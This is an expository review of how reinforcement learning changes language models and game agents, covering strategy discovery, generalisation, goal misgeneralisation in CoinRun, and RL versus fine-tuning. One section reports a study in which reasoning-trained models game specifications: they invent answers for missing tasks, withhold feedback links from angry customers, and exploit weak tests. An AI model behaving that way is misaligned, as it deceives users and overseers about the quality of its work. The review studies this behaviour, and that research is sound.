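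But composition often fails. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and then tested them on problems that needed two of these skills. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but most of the gains did not carry over to the combined problems. On problems that called for a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

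Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a result that conflicts with Yuan's. Their model had the separate skills, but it improved at chains of three to five problems only if it had seen chains of two before reinforcement learning. The starting success rate may explain this. If a model almost never completes a chain, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and a few examples of short chains may raise the rate enough for learning to begin. If so, the two experiments could differ only in how often their models combined skills by accident.

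Shen and colleagues describe work by Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) in which training led to abrupt success on some problems that the base model had failed, while others never improved. Discovering a new strategy would look like this, but the two-action policy-gradient rule also produces a long plateau followed by a sharp rise when the better action starts out very rare. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how often the model used the successful strategy during the plateau, and measuring a rate of one in 100,000 takes a very large number of samples.

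### Chess moves before and after training

Chess makes such measurements easier because each position has a limited number of legal moves. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 sampled lines of reasoning per puzzle. They then sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move:

- In *ground-truth amplification*, the correct move was already among the model's top three and became more probable.
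- In *tail discovery*, the correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- In *wrong-mode amplification*, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more probable.

On easy puzzles, training mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification became more common. In one hard puzzle, the correct move rose from near the bottom to the model's first choice, while a wrong move kept a substantial share.

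The researchers also tested the simplest version of the sharpening view, in which training raises every move's probability to the same power and then rescales. With a power of 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best single power removed only 17% of the difference between the old policy and the new one. Uniform sharpening keeps moves in the same order, so it cannot lift a lower-ranked move into the top three. Sharpening whole lines of reasoning could still reorder the moves, because a move backed by one common line can overtake a move backed by many rare ones.

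A move can count as tail discovery without being new to the model, because the 5% threshold is generous. A typical middlegame position has about 30 legal moves, so a player who moved at random would choose each one about 3% of the time. A correct move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 16 samples 48% of the time. The results show that training can promote moves the model rarely chose before, but not that it can find moves that were previously out of reach.

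Pass@1 rose throughout training, but Pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models, partly because the wrong moves that training reinforced offset the correct ones it made more likely. In their written lines of play, the models considered more and better candidate moves, but they did not search more deeply and still rarely found the full solution when it was long. Much of the gain therefore came from better execution of the search they had already learned.

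### Counting strategies in mathematics and code

Cheng and colleagues tried to count strategies in ordinary language-model answers. They took 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, before and after training on mathematics. Another language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped the descriptions, without information about which version of Qwen had written each answer. A separate model checked the grouping. Answers that differed only in notation or in mistakes counted as the same strategy. Two answers counted as different strategies if, for example, one simplified a formula and the other searched through every case.

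By this count, the number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model's answers used three strategies, and all 16 of the trained model's answers used the most common of these. But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

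Sixteen samples are too few to treat the 12.7% as the share of answers with new strategies. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers will be absent from a batch of 16 in 44% of cases. A second batch of 16 answers from the same base model would also contain strategies missing from the first.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the base model uses one strategy 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. A batch of 16 answers would contain 3.24 strategies on average, the same number Cheng and colleagues found. In a second batch from the same model, an average of 8.8% of answers would use a strategy missing from the first.

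Suppose training lowers the main strategy to 71%, raises one of the rare ones from 5% to 24%, and leaves the other three sharing 5%. The trained model's answers would contain 2.7 strategies on average, and 12.8% of the answers would use a strategy missing from the base model's batch. These figures almost exactly match both published results, even though the example contains no new strategy. Real questions differ from one another, so some of the published 12.7% may still reflect strategies that the base model almost never used. A second batch from the base model would give a baseline for judging how much.

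The same researchers measured coverage with 1,024 answers per problem, a much stronger test. The models included Gemma, an open model from Google, and the problems included BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets. Both models had trained only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1,024 before | Pass@1,024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
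| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34% | 51% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16% | 30% |

Coverage can clearly move in either direction, but the AIME changes are too small to support either side. Each AIME set has 30 questions. Qwen lost two on the 2024 set, one that the base model had answered correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and one that it had answered correctly once. It gained two on the 2025 set, one of them with a single correct answer. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.29%, so several of these questions could switch between solved and unsolved if someone repeated the test.

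Some individual problems give much stronger evidence. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma's correct answers rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024 attempts. Even if its original success rate was as high as 0.29%, that is about a 250-fold increase. Success rates can also fall sharply. Qwen's base model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, using an efficient sorting method. After training on mathematics and code together, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation for either change.

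Cheng and colleagues use a simplified policy that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They also prove that shifting probability among this policy's existing strategies is enough to broaden or narrow coverage. The outcome depends mostly on problems with a success rate of about 1/N. Coverage grows if training favours the strategies that those problems need, and shrinks if it favours others. The opposite findings of Yue and colleagues and ProRL could therefore both be correct, since the same process may have had opposite effects on the models and problems they tested.

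### A difference in kind or in probability

The best argument that reinforcement learning only makes existing strategies more probable starts from the update rule. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of answers sampled from the current policy, so it reinforces only answers the model could already write. Experiments that control the model's starting strategies support this view. In Krishnamurthy's experiments, a model that started with only backward reasoning never found a better way to solve the problems that suited forward reasoning, even though forward reasoning would have earned far more reward.

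The best counterargument is that a probability above zero is too weak a standard for having an ability. A network with random weights assigns some probability to every correct proof, but it can't do mathematics. The policy also changes during training, so a later version may find answers that the base model would never produce in practice.

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes the solution about once in ten million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost certainly earn no reward. If the model first trains on shorter problems and reaches 90% accuracy per step, it will complete the ten-step solution 35% of the time. Each update only changed probabilities, but the model can now do something it practically never did before. The success of *Composition-RL* on longer chains fits this account.

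There might still be a difference in kind inside the network that counting answers cannot detect. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for one by tracing which attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text, mattered for reasoning before and after training. Fine-tuning and distillation made many additional heads important, whereas GRPO made relatively few important and kept or dropped them as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of pathways the network already has.

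That supports the sharpening view, but their method has not yet been shown to identify the parts that matter. Switching off the added heads in a small distilled model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a drop of about one question out of 30. Doing the same in a larger distilled model raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

On the present evidence, a "new" strategy is best understood as one that training has made more probable. None of these experiments shows a strategy that the base model could not have produced, and no finite sample could show that. But the change in probability can matter as much as a difference in kind would. Someone who can make only 1,000 attempts gains little from a strategy that appears once in ten million answers until training makes it common. Researchers who claim that a model has learned a new strategy should therefore report how often the strategy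 appeared before training, how often it appeared afterwards, and how many answers they sampled.

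## Generalisation: whether learned strategies carry over to new situations

A strategy reinforced in training may stop working when the situation changes, depending largely on what has changed. For example, a program that has learned to leave one maze might have to start from an unfamiliar square or solve a new maze from the same generator. The dynamics might also change, as when the floor becomes slippery and some steps carry the program two squares instead of one. The program might face a new task, such as pushing a box through the maze, or a new goal, such as reaching a fountain in the middle instead of the exit.

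Success with one of these changes is weak evidence of success with the others. A program that has stored the best move for every square can solve the old maze from any starting square, but its stored moves are useless in a new maze. If a program's observations don't indicate which goal now counts, it can reach a new goal only by luck.

Changing only the start is therefore an easy test to pass. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites maze experiments in which random starting positions often failed to stop agents from memorising particular levels. Randomly repeating the agent's actions, which defeated the Brute on Atari, often failed too.

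Generalisation also differs from policy refinement, which is improvement on the training distribution, and either can happen without the other. The table below gives an example of each combination. Two come from work on video games by Cobbe and colleagues and a follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). The other two come from work on language models trained on mathematics, by Cheng and colleagues and in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

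| | Better in new situations | Worse in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Better in training | Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 72% to 80% and its programming score from 59% to 83%. | Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 76% to 87%, but its tool-use score fell from 31% to 23%. |
| Worse in training | Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on 16,000 game levels instead of 100. It solved 89% of its training levels instead of 99%, but 88% of unseen levels instead of 67%. | Cobbe and colleagues swapped a game-playing network for a smaller one. It almost completely failed to learn, and also did worse on unseen levels. |

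The "training" scores for the language models come from new questions of the kind they trained on, while those for the games come from the training levels themselves. On a learning curve that plotted only those levels, the agent trained on 100 levels would rank first, although it is far worse at levels it has not practised.

### How many levels an agent needs

The agent with 16,000 levels was playing CoinRun, a game that Cobbe and colleagues built to measure generalisation. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one set and test it on another. The difference between the two scores is the train–test gap. Every agent in this table trained for 256 million steps, and the figures are shares of levels solved:

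| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The agents with unlimited levels played about two million of them, nearly all only once. With the same amount of training, an agent with 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, which gives it many chances to learn moves that suit only those levels. The deeper network needed far fewer levels to close the gap. Making the agent's actions more random during training also helped, more than standard remedies such as a penalty on large weights.

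In a follow-up, Cobbe and colleagues extended the method to 16 games, called Procgen, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment, they imitated Atari by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But putting the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

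A small gap can mean that agents play badly on both training and unseen levels, as happened in some Procgen games, so the score on unseen levels is more useful than the gap. Extra levels can also raise the training score. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The score on unseen levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, in which agents learn skills on some levels that help them on others.

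### A skilled agent that pursues the wrong thing

In all the ordinary CoinRun levels, old and new, the coin was at the right-hand end, so an agent could earn the full reward either by seeking the coin or by running to the right. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), states formally that a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are the same function on every training level. The returns and updates are then also the same, so the reward cannot favour one policy over the other. Which policy the agent learns depends on the network and on which pattern is easier for it to pick up.

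*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested trained agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skill in the new situation but uses it to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that dies or gets stuck on the way fails for a different reason, because it lacks skill.

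More varied training reduces the failure. As the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose, agents increasingly learned to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over only the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Even a little variation means that always running right earns less reward than seeking the coin. If the coin is randomly placed on 10% of training levels, and an agent that always runs right misses it on half of those, the agent loses 5% of its possible reward, so training steadily favours seeking the coin.

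The word "goal" may overstate what the agent has learned. *CoinRun* compared a trained agent with a program that cycled at random among three rightward moves, and the trained agent did only 3.63% better. Even that gain may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can run to the right out of habit, without representing the end of the level as something to reach. The same behaviour would also count as successful generalisation if the designers had wanted an agent that always reaches the end of the level.

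### When a strategy transfers between problems

In a language model, a strategy learned on one problem can raise or lower the chance of solving another. Cheng and colleagues prove a theorem about this for their simplified strategy-choosing policy, which represents each problem as a list of numbers, its features. The overlap between a new problem and a training problem measures how similar their features are, and it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. After training on one problem, each strategy's probability on the new problem follows this rule:

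new probability ∝ base probability × (probability after training / probability before training)^overlap

The fraction in brackets refers to the training problem. If there are several training problems, each contributes its own factor.

Suppose training raises the probability of using algebra on one problem from 30% to 90%, and lowers the probability of drawing a diagram from 70% to 10%. Suppose also that a new problem has an overlap of 0.5 with the first, and that the base model uses each strategy on it half the time. The rule multiplies the weight of algebra by √3, or 1.73, and the weight of the diagram by √(1/7), or 0.38, so the trained model uses algebra 82% of the time. This helps if algebra works on the new problem, but if only the diagram works, the model's chance of choosing a valid strategy has dropped from 50% to 18%.

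If training continues until the policy settles, with a vanishingly small penalty for drift, the model uses only the strategies with the highest total overlap on a new problem. A strategy's total overlap is the sum of the new problem's overlaps with all the training problems on which that strategy works. The strategies that remain keep the relative proportions they had in the base model. If none of them works on the new problem, the model fails it, even if the base model often solved it.

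The theorem explains how transfer and forgetting can come from the same process, but it is hard to use for forecasting. It assumes fixed features, whereas training changes the features of a real network. A forecast would also require measuring the overlaps and the valid strategies for every test problem, which is difficult.

### The same training, opposite effects

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

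| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

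On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell, although a few of these changes were under one point. The difference may be due to the models' earlier training rather than their families. Qwen was a base model, whereas Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so they had different things left to learn.

A lower score doesn't always mean that the model has lost the underlying ability. For example, one ToolUse task was to find five facts about axolotls. Qwen's base model made one correct call to the fact-finding tool. After the mathematics training, it made the same correct call, but then wrote an imaginary continuation of the exchange and repeated the call. The grader marked it wrong because the task did not allow this extra behaviour.

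### From mathematics to conversation

Cheng and colleagues used only one kind of reward, but the training material and the reward can each affect how far a model's gains spread. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 prompts, either mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences.

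| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone greatly improved the model's conversational ability, but left it far behind the model trained on chat. Adding more questions with checkable answers did not close this gap. General-Reasoner, trained with 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. The reward model also didn't help much when the prompts were all mathematics. The largest conversational gains needed both open-ended prompts and a reward based on more than the final answer.

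In the other direction, chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. The main exception was the hardest problems, from the AIME, where mathematics training led to a score of 14.3% and chat training to 11.7%.

All three kinds of training added 23 or 24 points in programming, though the mathematics problems contained almost no programming. This similarity suggests that much of the gain may come from something any of these runs would teach a base model, such as giving a complete answer to the question asked. Yin and colleagues found that better formatting did not explain the gains on MATH500. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to between 19.6% and 21.6%, while only 1.8% of answers before training had correct reasoning in the wrong format. But that analysis covers mathematics, so it doesn't show what improved in programming or chat.

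### Gaming the specification outside training

Unwanted behaviour can also spread beyond the training tasks. Specification gaming means getting a high score through an action that the designers or users did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can do this for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, the model must complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model knows that the scoring program only loosely checks that every task has an answer in the right format. It games the specification if it invents an answer without mentioning the missing description. In another setting, a customer-service model can protect its rating by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

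Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning. All four trained versions gamed the specification more often, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 43% in the five non-coding settings and by 301% in the three coding settings. These increases are relative, so a 301% rise would take a rate of 5% to about 20%.

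The models' training had included programming problems, so the coding settings were closer to what they had practised. The models may have learned to exploit faulty tests during training and continued to do so in these settings. Ordinary training in reasoning may also have led to this behaviour, even if the models did no gaming at that stage, and the researchers leave both explanations open. The rise outside coding is smaller but is better evidence of wide generalisation, because those settings had less in common with the training problems.

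Greater competence could explain part of the increase, because some of the earlier versions struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings and so could not game them. A learned disposition to seek reward would also fit the results, but it cannot be separated from greater skill using the rates alone. The pairs also do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because some models had also trained with reward models on a wider range of tasks, and one had received additional training on preferred and rejected answers.

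### Strategy or surface cues in tic-tac-toe

A model can score well on new problems because it understands them or because it picks up on cues in how they are presented. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) examined this in tic-tac-toe, where a program can list every position and its best moves. They trained three small language models with GRPO and tested them on positions left out of training. In one version, they also excluded every rotation and reflection of those positions from training.

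The trained models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, compared with 0.4% to 8.0% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format. Excluding rotations and reflections of practised positions made little difference, so the models had not simply copied moves from those positions. But their accuracy depended heavily on how the board was described. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was shown as a grid of characters instead of described in words. Replacing X and O with other symbols reduced accuracy less.

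When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only 57.7% of the time on unfamiliar boards and 56.7% on familiar ones. This suggests the models had not learned that the boards were equivalent. A player can be inconsistent in this way and still play well, because many positions have several equally good moves.

Nagar and Tan then used probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. The probes identified whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly both before and after training. They scored 0.861 before training and 0.856 after it for the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For symmetry they scored 0.686 and 0.684. Training made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers but hardly changed what the probes could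 recover. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by relying more on information already explicit in the prompt rather than by forming new strategic concepts.

The behavioural results support this conclusion better than the internal ones do. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, the probes perfectly identified impossible boards, yet the models played on them as if nothing were wrong. In a more direct test, the researchers copied the network's activity from one board to another in 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. With copying near the end of the network, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying in the middle layers had no effect, so the change that training made there does not seem to determine the choice of move.

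The probes also read the network at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would miss a threat that the model worked out while writing. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

### Learning from rewards or from worked answers

The main alternative to reinforcement learning at this stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers token by token. Cheng and colleagues summarise several studies that favour reinforcement learning. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found in 2025 that it generalised better to unseen rules and altered images in arithmetic and navigation tasks. Maggie Huan and colleagues found that it transferred to more subjects and preserved more of the model's earlier performance. Howard Chen and colleagues found that a major reason the model forgets less is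 that it learns from its own answers rather than someone else's.

The transfer theorem suggests another reason. Reinforcement learning can strengthen every strategy that works on a training problem, whereas imitation strengthens only the one in the worked answer. Imitation can therefore cause a model to lose a valid strategy that the teacher did not use.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. They suggest that Qwen kept more of its other abilities because the larger model came from the same family and solved problems in a more familiar way.

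Some of the measured forgetting is probably a failure to answer in a usable form. Both fine-tuned models scored zero on HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains false information. Guessing would get about half of these right, so lost knowledge alone cannot explain a zero. In a similar comparison by Yin and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics solutions fell from 43.4% to 10.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%.

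Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning has no general advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Qwen scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME after supervised fine-tuning and 33.1% after reinforcement learning. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 56.1% and 47.3% respectively, so imitation can transfer to another subject. Reinforcement learning caused forgetting too, as Qwen's scores on tool use and instruction-following show.

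The comparison is also uneven, because Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning. Larger changes to a model may cause more forgetting, whichever method produces them. The evidence supports the practical claim that typical reinforcement-learning runs disturb a model's other abilities less than typical supervised fine-tuning runs. It gives weaker support to the idea that reward is inherently a better training signal. Testing that idea would require comparing models that had changed by similar amounts.

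### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Tests can show only how a model did on the questions chosen. A generalisation bound uses the results on the training questions to guarantee a minimum average score on new ones. Zhu and colleagues derived such a bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a reward of 0 or 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

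Here m is the number of training questions, n is the number of answers sampled per question, and C is the number of bits needed to store the change that training made to the weights. A change that fits into a few bits can store few memorised answers, so a high score on many questions must reflect something more general.

With 10,000 questions, 16 answers to each and δ at 5%, a change of 100 bits gives a penalty of 8 percentage points. A model that scores 70% in training would then have a guaranteed accuracy of 62%. With a change of 10,000 bits, the penalty is 74 points, which is more than the training score, so no accuracy is guaranteed.

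Ordinary training produces changes far larger than that, so Zhu and colleagues first train a strong model with reinforcement learning, then teach a second model to reproduce its behaviour with very few adjustable numbers. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and their changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy. This is strong evidence that improvements from reinforcement learning can be more than memorised answers.

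The guarantee applies to the compressed model, not to the stronger model used to train it. It also covers average reward, not the reward on any particular question. If the grader accepts gamed answers, the bound guarantees a high score from that grader whether or not the answers are good.

Most importantly, the new questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions. To cover a different distribution, Zhu and colleagues need labelled questions from it, and the bound then works like an ordinary test with a margin of error. With 1,000 questions and a 5% chance that the bound fails, that margin is about 4 percentage points. The theory does not cover environments that change between training and use. For example, a similar bound for a CoinRun agent could correctly guarantee 95% success on new levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but the agent might still run past a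 coin placed anywhere else.

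## What it would mean for an agent to notice a reward pattern

The CoinRun agent's score could not show whether the agent had represented the pattern in its rewards or had only learned a habit that fitted the pattern. The difference is easier to examine in a much smaller, invented task.

An agent faces two levers, and on every trial exactly one of them gives a reward of 1. The rewarded lever alternates between left and right. After each trial, a lamp lights up above the rewarded lever.

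An agent that pulls left with a fixed probability p wins with probability p on half of the trials and 1 − p on the other half, so it wins 50% of trials on average, whatever p is. An agent that repeats a lever after a win and switches after a loss does worse. It wins at most once, because after its first loss it switches levers every time the reward does and so keeps losing.

A value learner can do much better if it treats the lit lamp as its state and stores four values, one for each lever under each lamp. When the left lamp is lit, the right lever always gives the reward, so its value rises towards 1 by the usual update rule while the left lever's stays at 0. Under the right lamp, the reverse happens. If the agent always pulls the lever with the higher value, it gets the reward every time. An agent that has worked out that the rewarded lever alternates does too, so we can no longer tell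 the two apart by their choices.

The two agents behave differently if someone replaces the levers with two buttons that also alternate. The value learner has no values for the buttons and has to guess. The other agent needs one trial to see which button gives the reward, and chooses correctly from then on.

The two agents also behave differently if someone keeps the levers but announces that the lever that gave the last reward will keep giving rewards. The agent that understood the alternation can get the reward on the next trial, but the value learner cannot use the announcement. If left keeps giving rewards, the left lamp stays lit, and under that lamp the value learner still favours right. With a step size of 0.1 and softmax choices at β = 3, it has only a 54% chance of trying left at least once in seven trials. If it always pulls the lever with the higher value, it never switches to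 left, because the value of right shrinks towards 0 but never drops below the 0 stored for left.

### Four places for a regularity

The value learner's knowledge of the pattern consists of stored values for particular lamps and levers. If a designer instead describes the agent's actions as "same lever as last time" and "other lever", the agent needs only one high value, for "other", which it can also use with the buttons. The designer has then done most of the noticing by building the regularity into the state description.

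A neural network can also use the last few trials to adjust its choices while its weights stay fixed, which is *in-context inference*. Finally, an agent can have a *representation of the regularity itself*, an internal state that stands for "it alternates" and that it can use in several ways, such as working out which lever will give the reward on trial 100, recognising that the pattern has broken, or combining the pattern with an announcement.

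| Agent | Levers, after training | New buttons that alternate | Told that the last lever to pay will keep paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values for each lever under each lamp | 100% | 50% at first | 0% at first |
| Values for "same" and "other" | 100% | 100% from the second trial | 0% at first |
| Network trained on many reward patterns | 100% after a few trials | 100% after a few trials | wrong for a few trials, then 100% |
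| Representation of "it alternates" | 100% | 100% from the second trial | 100% |

The network's row is for a network that was trained on both alternating and constant levers and has no way to receive the announcement. The last row is for an agent that understands language and expects the buttons to work like the levers.

Explicit noticing, unlike implicit value updating, requires the representation described in the last row of the table. It does not require conscious experience, and the figures in the table would be the same whether or not the agent feels anything when it represents a pattern.

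### Learning to learn

Ordinary reward learning can produce a network that adapts quickly to each new task without further weight changes, which makes such a network the hard case. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, slow weight updates over many related tasks produce this ability.

In the classic example, from the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two objects, one of which always had food under it. He introduced a new pair of objects every six trials, according to *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*. At first the monkeys needed many trials to learn each pair. The review *Structure learning in action* reports that in later blocks they chose correctly on more than 95% of second trials. The first choice with a new pair can only be a guess, so by then a single outcome was enough for them to learn which object had the food. Harlow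 called this ability a learning set.

The monkeys may have needed only the rule "keep choosing an object that gave a reward and switch from one that didn't", which earns at most one reward on the alternating levers but works perfectly here. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) shows that a simplified version of Harlow's task, with the same two objects throughout and only two trials per episode, is identical to a test of whether two things are the same or different. Harlow's own task is harder because the objects keep changing, so the monkeys had to treat an unfamiliar object as "the one that just gave a reward". But they did not need to represent the rule in a form they could use for anything else.

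In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues produced the same effect in a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. They trained it on 20,000 episodes, each with 100 pulls on two levers whose payoff rates changed between episodes. The network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. They then froze the weights and tested it on new episodes, where it had lower regret than two standard algorithms designed for such problems, though not as low as the theoretical optimum. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

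The network had learned a method that differed from the algorithm that trained it. When payoffs changed quickly, it gave more weight to recent rewards. In a task with 11 levers, it first pulled one that paid little but revealed which of the others paid most. It also learned assumptions from its training tasks. After training on pairs of levers whose payoff rates always added up to 1, it did well on similar pairs but worse on pairs with unrelated rates, because the weight updates had built in a regularity that it kept using where it was false.

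In 43% of runs of the best architecture on a version of Harlow's task with pictures, the network chose the rewarded picture from the second trial onwards, even with pictures it had never seen. Wang and colleagues describe this as an implicit understanding of the task. More precisely, the network infers which picture is rewarded and holds that in its activity. The rule that one picture is rewarded throughout an episode is built into the weights, and the tests don't show that the network could use the rule for any other purpose.

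Rats can learn a rule that conflicts with repeating the choice that was just rewarded. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, trained four rats in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. While a rat stayed in a patch, each visit to a port cut the chance of reward on the next visit to that port by 80%, and the chance recovered only when the rat went to another patch. Over about 9,500 trials each, the rats became more likely to leave a patch straight after a reward. They also often returned to the best patch even when they had just been rewarded in a poorer one.

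Activity recorded in the prefrontal cortex also changed. Early on, it shifted in opposite directions after a reward and after a miss. Later it shifted towards leaving in both cases, and it reset on the way to a new patch, before the rat knew whether that patch would give a reward. Sun and colleagues interpret this as inference from a learned rule. The evidence is suggestive, but a value learner whose state included the number of visits since arrival could make the same choices, and the reset might reflect a stored value for "just arrived".

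### Scores in a language model's context

In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a language model receives its own scores as input, which it never does under GRPO. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then prompted it again with all its earlier answers and their scores. The answers improved as the context grew, even when the model itself had supplied the scores. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning emerges while the model is in use.

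Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with controls in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They tested models on two programming benchmarks and a text-based science game, replacing the true scores with flipped or random ones or leaving them out. The models improved over repeated attempts almost as much under these controls as with the true scores, even when flipping gave the worst programs the best scores.

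The earlier answers seemed to matter more than their scores. With no memory, 16.3% of new programs matched one of ten earlier ones. Showing the model those ten without scores raised the share to 34.3%. Adding true scores also made the model reproduce the best earlier program more often (3.0%, up from 1.8%) and the worst less often (2.5%, down from 3.1%). Shuffled or corrupted answers helped about as much as real ones, as long as they were relevant to the task.

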